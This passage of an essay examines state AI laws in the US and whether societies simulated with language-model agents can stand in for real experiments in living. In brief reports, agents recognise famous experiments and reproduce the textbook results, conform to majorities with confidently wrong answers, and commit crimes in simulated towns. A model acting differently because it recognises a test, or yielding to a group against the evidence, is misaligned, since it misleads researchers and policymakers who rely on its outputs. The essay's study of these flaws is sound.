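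MacAskill does not expect everyone to agree either. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to hold the right values and act on them, even in fairly good conditions. They put more hope in bargains between groups that want different things. His predictions are therefore similar to those of Leibo and colleagues, and the disagreement is mainly about the purpose of variety. MacAskill thinks some ways of living may really be better than others, and that a peaceful world which never discovered them would have missed something important. Leibo and colleagues think there is no such truth to discover, and that progress consists of people with different outlooks finding better ways to live together.

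The difference matters most when a practice is terrible. MacAskill can say that a slaveholding society is getting something wrong, whatever its neighbours think. Leibo and colleagues say that societies can defend certain prohibitions, such as those on war crimes, as widely shared practical principles. This defence works for a prohibition that already has support, but it would have done little for slaves in 1700, when few governments objected to slavery. Leibo and colleagues also have a reasonable worry about views like MacAskill's, because people who believe they have found the right answer have a motive to end the variety that could prove them wrong.

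### The dispute over state AI laws

Politicians in the United States are fighting over whether states may set their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans revived the idea in November.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), Trump argued that having many different state rules was too risky for an industry competing with China. Critics in both parties worried that stopping the states would benefit companies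 that already faced little oversight. The White House said it would spare state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

State legislators still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The Illinois legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that borrowed from California's and New York's laws on preventing AI catastrophes and added a requirement for independent audits. Both Republican and Democratic states restricted how chatbots may interact with children. This agreement across parties is encouraging, given DellaVigna and Kim's finding that state laws now spread mainly along party lines. But Illinois legislators had few results to learn from, since California's law had been in force for less than six months.

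In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, due to take effect in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that relies mainly on notices to the public. Because the original law never took effect, nobody will find out what it would have done.

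In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would divide decisions about AI between Congress and the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

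There is a good argument for dividing the work this way. A company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules about training also affect Texans, who had no vote on them, while a Texas rule about how landlords may use the model mainly affects Texas. States also can't run separate trials of rules about development. If Illinois requires an audit of a model, people in Ohio use the same audited model, so researchers could compare the years before and after the law but not the two states.

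The cost of complying with many different laws is a weaker argument in this case. Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 to check a product against each law. Checking fifty laws would cost $500,000, a quarter of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million but a thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. State laws on catastrophic risks apply mainly to large developers, who can afford this. The cost is a serious problem for laws that reach small companies. States could reduce it by using the same wording wherever they want the same thing, since differences in paperwork add cost without helping anyone learn.

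Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor under AI regulation into a ceiling. He said that states had protected people for two decades while Congress stalled. This is probably the best argument for state laws on AI development. They provide some protection if Congress does nothing, even though we learn less from them than from other state laws.

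By early December 2026, Congress had not passed either side's solution. Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal law does. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

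Trahan's version would let states test stricter rules but not looser ones, so no state could drop a federal rule to find out whether it was useless. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws protects people more. For example, a law that made companies publish all their safety tests might help both customers and criminals.

### When the harm crosses every border

The worst dangers from AI would spread beyond the state that allowed them, so Brandeis's idea that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country does not apply to them. Suppose 50 places each allow a kind of AI development that has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a worldwide disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 40 per cent. A disaster would also harm people in places that banned the development, just as a disease designed with a computer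 could infect people in an Amish district that refuses every computer.

People would also learn very little from such trials before they went wrong. The chance of three years without a disaster is 97 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 99.7 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. After three such years, the odds that the risk is the lower one should therefore rise by less than 3 per cent.

Competition makes this worse. A country that is cautious on its own may fall behind one that isn't. Trump's appeal to the race with China rests on this reasoning. Leibo and colleagues describe two obstacles to a joint effort. Countries may hesitate to start because they doubt that others will join, or because they disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable. Once the effort is under way, each has a reason to free-ride. Letting each community choose for itself solves neither problem, so these risks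 call for common rules that extend beyond one country.

A common rule can itself become lock-in. To limit this, it should cover only grave harms that cross borders, and it should expire unless legislators renew it, as the override in the June draft would. The draft's line between development and use doesn't quite separate harms that cross borders from those that stay local. Attacking a power grid with an AI model counts as use, but the harm can spread across several states. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, though that law endangers nobody in other states.

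### Which questions can local trials inform?

| Question about AI | What local trials could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Should employers use it to choose whom to hire? | Who gets hired and how well they do, within a few years | Effects on applicants if every employer used the same system |
| Should young children have AI tutors? | Test scores soon, adult lives after decades | The later effects, if no schools are left without tutors for comparison |
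| Should chatbots be allowed to act as children's friends? | Changes in loneliness and friendships | Some of the effect, if children use services from elsewhere |
| Should developers pay for outside audits? | Whether auditors find problems | Differences between states, since they all use the same models |
| How likely is a worldwide disaster? | Almost nothing | The disaster itself, until it is too late |
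| Should a country slow down AI development? | What it costs to slow down alone | What would happen if rivals slowed down too |

Where local trials can help, communities may still draw different conclusions from the results. Suppose several towns find that software chooses better workers than human interviewers. One town might keep its interviewers anyway because its people think applicants deserve to be heard by a person. Leibo and colleagues would be content to let that difference last. MacAskill would want the towns to keep comparing results in case one of them is making a mistake, and they can do that only while some still use interviewers.

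## Could simulated societies replace lived experiments?

Local trials of AI take time, and some need towns that have not yet adopted it. A council in a hurry might therefore want to try a rule on a simulated society first. This is a set of AI agents, usually run on language models, that researchers set up to act as people or communities. A simulation can cover a year in an afternoon, and a bad rule would seem to hurt nobody. But the council would need some reason to think that real people would react the same way.

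### How to build one

To simulate a society, researchers give each agent a profile, put the agents in a setting, decide how they can interact, and choose what to measure. The computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues established this approach in *Generative Agents* (2023) with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents. Each agent kept a memory of what happened to it, drew general conclusions from that memory and planned its day. After two simulated days, the researchers asked every agent who was running for mayor, whether it knew about a Valentine's Day party, and which other agents it knew. The share of pairs who knew each other had risen from 17 to 74 per cent, and only six of the 453 answers about other agents were invented.

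Smallville showed that agents can spread news and make acquaintances believably. It had no real counterpart, so nobody could check whether a town of those 25 people would have behaved like that. Later researchers have based their agents on real people, which makes some checks possible.

### Do agents answer like the people they copy?

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The same people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model what they knew about one person, except the answer they wanted to predict, and told it to answer as that person. The participants answered the questions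 again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The table gives the results from the paper's revised version of November 2026.

| Way of predicting a person's survey answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Agent that knows only age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
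| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 2024 version became known for its figure of 85 per cent, which is the agents' accuracy divided by people's accuracy in repeating their own answers. By the same calculation, the best agents in the revised version score 92 per cent, but always choosing the most common answer, which requires no AI, scores 75 per cent. Interviews clearly help, though less than readers might assume from the 85 per cent figure.

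The agents did not help predict what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the agents with the most information were off by 0.29 on average in the games, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The agents' choices were too close to the ones that would earn them the most. This is a serious weakness in a replacement for experiments in living, which depend on what people do when they have something to lose.

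A larger test had weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave each person and their twin the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a particular article. The twins' answers were 74.8 per cent accurate, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, compared with 74.6 per cent for agents given only basic facts about the person and 62.9 per cent for random answers. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. A whole population of twins estimated what people think on average about as well as asking ten real people would.

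These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins could predict which people would give higher answers than others to the same question. The 2024 study calculated correlations across many questions for each person, which is an easier test because a model gets credit for predicting preferences that nearly everybody shares. Peng and colleagues also used new questions on subjects far from those covered by the twins' data. They found that the twins relied heavily on stereotypes, but Park and colleagues report in their revised study that interviews can largely correct this. Their best agents agreed with the person they were copying more often than with an agent given no information about that person.

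### Predicting the results of experiments

A council usually needs to know how a change would affect people on average, and language models are better at predicting average effects than at copying individuals. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, so the model was not simply repeating results from its training data.

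The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It confirms the strong correlation, but finds a weaker one in 15 "megastudies", which each test many treatments at once. In both collections the model did about as well as the combined guesses of human forecasters. The economist Steve Bickley notes that the effects it predicted were around twice the size of the real ones. A council could use such a model to decide which of two leaflets will persuade more people, but not to decide whether either would persuade enough people to justify printing it.

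In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data. But in most of these experiments, people read something and answer questions a few minutes later. In field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives, models have had particular trouble predicting results that involve ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, the subjects closest to moral learning.

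### When the agents deal with one another

Even agents that answer well alone may not make a realistic society. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired up 24 agents and rewarded both members of a pair if they chose the same letter from a list of ten. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. With most of the models they tried, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. This bias came from the interaction, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed it. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people.

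AI agents also conform to majorities. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes models that passed a simple visual test alone but confidently gave wrong answers under group pressure. People do this too, but a simulation is useful only if its agents do it about as often and for similar reasons. Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, reports that agents on an AI-only social network of 32,000 clustered with similar agents and influenced one another, much as people do, but their toxic posts followed different patterns from people's.

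*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about groups. It recreated three foreign policy experiments with a language model playing the participants. One of them tests whether people judge the same proposal differently depending on who wrote it. Participants either discussed each problem as equals or advised a leader who made the decision. The simulated groups reacted in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guesses would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time. The original experiments also appeared in 2022, before the model's release, so its training data may have included accounts of them.

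The choice of model can matter more than anything the researchers meant to study. According to Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026), a Chinese report on simulated societies, the company Emergence AI ran five towns on different models. Every agent survived in the Claude town, which had no crimes, and in the Gemini town, which had 683. All the agents died in the GPT and Grok towns, and only three survived in a town with a mixture of models. A council that had seen just one of these towns might have mistaken the behavior of one company's software for human nature.

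Much smaller changes can also alter the outcome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) shows this with four models in a cooperation game and a simulated social network. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends matching the checks to the strength of the claim, the openness of the simulation and what is at stake. By that standard, a simulation meant to justify a law would need the strictest checks.

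Few simulations would pass them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reviews 576 simulation studies. When its researchers showed the agents' instructions to six recent models, the models recognised the experiment 65 per cent of the time. An agent that recognises a famous study of conformity may reproduce the textbook result. About half of the instructions also pushed agents towards a particular outcome, such as by telling them to show confirmation bias in a simulation of how fake news spreads. When the researchers repeated five experiments without these flaws, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. An earlier, smaller check with older models found a recognition rate of 51 per cent, so the problem may grow as models improve.

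### Options that nobody has lived with

All of these validation studies compare agents with people who have already answered the question. Experiments in living are most valuable when nobody can answer the question yet, because nobody has lived with the option. People already use simulations for such questions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) has simulated adults with different levels of skill evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and mentions another project that gave a basic income to a society of more than 10,000 agents. No population has lived under either policy on a national scale for long enough to show whether the agents are right.

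Findings by Park and colleagues suggest why this is hard. They found that a model gets its answers from an interview in two ways. Sometimes the person has more or less stated the answer while talking about something else. Otherwise the model combines what the person said with general knowledge, for instance inferring that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When a way of life is new, no interview describes what it is like, and the model's general knowledge comes from people who lived in other ways.

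But few options are completely new. Suppose someone had interviewed the Amish of Lancaster County in 1900, before they had telephones. The interviews would have described many visits, quarrels and bits of gossip, and a good model might have predicted from them that telephones would spread gossip faster. Predicting whether families would then give up their telephones would have been much harder, because that depended on how much they came to enjoy them, how bad the quarrels were and what the members of each church said to one another about it.

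Changes of feeling are even harder to simulate. According to Fuerstein, many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage after years of knowing married gay couples. A simulation built from interviews in 1990 would have started from what people felt then and would have had to predict how those years would affect them. Bickley similarly says that simulated respondents have no lived experience or real stake in the issue, and that this may matter most for emerging issues. Even a correct prediction would leave open whether the new practice had improved people's judgement or only changed it.

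Agents may also change their minds for the wrong reasons. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) replayed 121 cases in which one agent had accepted another's proposal, changing the message each time. The agents took the proposed action 5.8 per cent of the time without the proposal, 35.5 per cent with the other agent's full argument, and 40.5 per cent when the action was only listed as available. The arguments apparently worked because they mentioned the action, not because of the reasons they gave. A debate among such agents would therefore be a poor guide to what people would learn from a debate.

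### A fairer test

A better test would use simulations to predict the later results of real policies that are absent from their training data. Researchers would pick places with different rules and give the agents only the information people had when the rules took effect. They would publish the predictions in advance and wait for the results that matter most, including what people think of a rule after living under it for years. They should also compare the simulation with cheaper methods, such as assuming that nothing will change or asking a few hundred local people to guess.

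Australia's age limit for social media would be a good test for simulations. Researchers could record predictions now about how the children who turn 16 in December 2028 will compare with slightly older ones, and what they will think of the law. But researchers would have to wait for the evidence before they could check the predictions. A quicker test would use a model trained only on texts written before 1970. It could predict how unilateral divorce would affect divorce and suicide rates, and researchers could compare its predictions with the later estimates straight away. They would need to test many policies, though, because someone who guessed at random whether each of twenty policies had helped or harmed would be right at least 14 times in about 6 per cent of attempts.

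Le and colleagues have come closest to such a test. They collected 1,260 AI policies and asked models to predict, from evidence dated before each decision, whether a policy would pass and which groups it would help or harm. In predicting help or harm, a small model they had trained on earlier policies scored 0.85 out of 1, while always giving the more common answer scored 0.38. But the correct answers came from records, researchers' own coding and expert analyses, and nobody had gone back to find out how the affected groups fared.

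Their results also show why forecasts should be compared with simple baselines. Knowing only whether a bill was before the US Congress or another legislature predicted its passage with a score of 0.86. A model that read the bill's text scored 0.80, or 0.89 when it was also given earlier events. One method that combined several agents scored 0.96, but it used models trained after most of the bills had been decided. Predictions of help and harm were worse when the work was split among agents, each playing one interested group, than when one model answered the whole question. So even if models become good at forecasting policies, this may not require a simulated society.

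Passing the test would justify more trust in simulations of policies like the ones tested. But as with the surrogate index, a link that held for past policies could still fail for a very different policy.

### Asking an idealised judge

Even if simulations could predict what people would think after living with a new practice, those people might still be tired, badly informed or prejudiced. Some philosophers and AI researchers would rather know what people would conclude if they had far more knowledge and time to think than anyone has. For example, *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a world as how good the paper's author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

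The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He wanted to give an AI system a goal without first writing down everything people value. He starts with records of how a real person responds to things and takes the simplest mathematical model that fits them. He then imagines the modelled person in a safe place with an enormously powerful computer. The person can think for as long as they like, run simulations of their own and ask for help from copies of themselves. Whatever they finally decide is valuable becomes the AI's goal. Nobody would have to run the whole process, because the AI could act on its best estimate of the result.

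Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later worried that an AI might not be able to reason about anything so abstract, and that the definition relies on the decisions of imaginary people very unlike real ones. After ten thousand years alone with a computer, such a person may no longer be a good judge of how a village should live.

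In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view of ethics behind such proposals, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. Carlsmith is drawn to the view but sees three problems with it. One is circularity, because people need values to decide which changes to themselves count as improvements. Another is indeterminacy, because there are many reasonable ways to idealise someone and they may lead to different values. He also worries about passivity, because someone who waits to find out what their ideal self would want is treating as a discovery something they may have to decide for themselves.

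Indeterminacy is the most serious problem for simulated experiments. Suppose someone could simulate Mill from the age of twenty. In one run he discovers Wordsworth, recovers from his depression and comes to think that some pleasures are better than others. In another he never reads Wordsworth, recovers for some other reason and remains a follower of Bentham. Both Mills are intelligent, sincere and well informed, and the simulation does not show which of them to believe. Communities such as a Hutterite colony and a town of libertarians would start even further apart. Each could simulate its members reflecting for a thousand years, and each might end up with a more sophisticated defence of what it already believed.

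Carlsmith allows that strong empirical assumptions could make the view more workable. The most useful would be that nearly all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, as in Leibo and colleagues' Axiom of Rational Convergence. If researchers started thousands of simulated agents from different values and the agents came to agree, that might not support the assumption. Agents running on similar models give similar answers and yield to majorities, so they could agree for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would show that this kind of reflection does not lead everyone to one conclusion. Simulations could still turn up arguments that a community had missed and could then judge for itself.

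### Could a simulated person be wronged?

Popper and Hänni see a problem with replacing a moral experiment with a simulation, whether the simulation is crude or perfect. A crude simulation may leave out whatever would have taught us something. For example, people imagining a case may dismiss a consideration as too small to matter, although it would have struck them at once in real life. A perfect simulation can plausibly teach everything that a real trial could, but the best simulation of a conscious person might itself be conscious. The experimenters would then owe it much of what they owe anyone else, and any harm from the experiment would fall on the simulated people instead.

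A model does not always need to feel something to predict it. An insurance company can estimate how many widowers will die within a year of their wives without simulating any grief, because many real people have already been widowed. A model can describe what it is like to lose a child or a job for the same reason. But there are no reports to learn from about a kind of life that nobody has lived, so it is less clear that a model could predict how bad that life would be without something in the model experiencing it. The dilemma is therefore hardest to escape for the new options that people would most like to simulate.

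There is no agreed test for whether a program has experiences. Even a small chance that it does could matter, because simulations are easy to repeat. Suppose a council tests a rule by simulating a village of 500 people a thousand times, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the agents can suffer as people do. If the rule turns out to be cruel, the expected number of victims is 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000, ten times as many as in one real village. This average is crude, since the agents probably either all suffer or none do, but it shows that moving a trial onto a computer is not automatically the cautious choice.

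Simulated people would also lack most of the protections that make a real experiment acceptable. They could not leave, and they would have no say in how the results were used. Their consent would mean little, because whoever writes an agent's character can also make it agree. Owen had great power over the villagers of New Lanark, but they arrived with wants he had not chosen. If simulations ever become detailed enough to raise these doubts, the people running them should at least avoid simulating severe suffering, and should not run a trial a thousand times when ten would be enough.

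### Ruling options out

A simulation can be useful without being that detailed, because showing that an idea fails often takes less detail than showing that it would be good to live with. Gaddy and colleagues challenged the claim that polygyny must leave many men without wives using a demographic model that included only ages, births, deaths and marriages. A simple simulation could also show a council that a proposed pension scheme runs out of money, or that a voting rule lets a small group block every decision, without simulating how anyone feels.

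Simulations built on language models can extend this to some questions about how people react. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with emergency planners, one of whom complained that existing tools represent a "blank human", without the social meanings that affect what people do in a crisis. The study concludes that language-model agents can help under the right conditions, but warns that users may overlook errors and biases as they come to trust a simulation. Planners can check some predictions in a drill, but predictions about a new form of marriage are harder to check.

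These simulations tend to exaggerate effects, so a council has some reason to drop a scheme if even the simulation predicts almost no benefit. A large predicted harm is weaker evidence, because the real harm may be much smaller. Where a few real people can take part, their answers should come first. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing people with simulated answers unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers to a human sample sometimes improved the estimate.

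Suppose there are 100 proposals for governing a new kind of town, and 20 of them would work. A coarse simulation rejects 60 per cent of the bad proposals and 10 per cent of the good ones, leaving 32 bad and 18 good. Real communities would then have to try 50 proposals instead of 100, and the share of trials that succeed would rise from 20 to 36 per cent. The number of failed trials would drop from 80 to 32, so many fewer people would live under rules that don't work.

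The drawback is that the simulation also rejected two good proposals. If every community relied on the same simulation, nobody would try them or discover the mistake. Communities could reduce this risk by letting willing adults try some of the rejected proposals, at least where the possible harm is small and easy to reverse.
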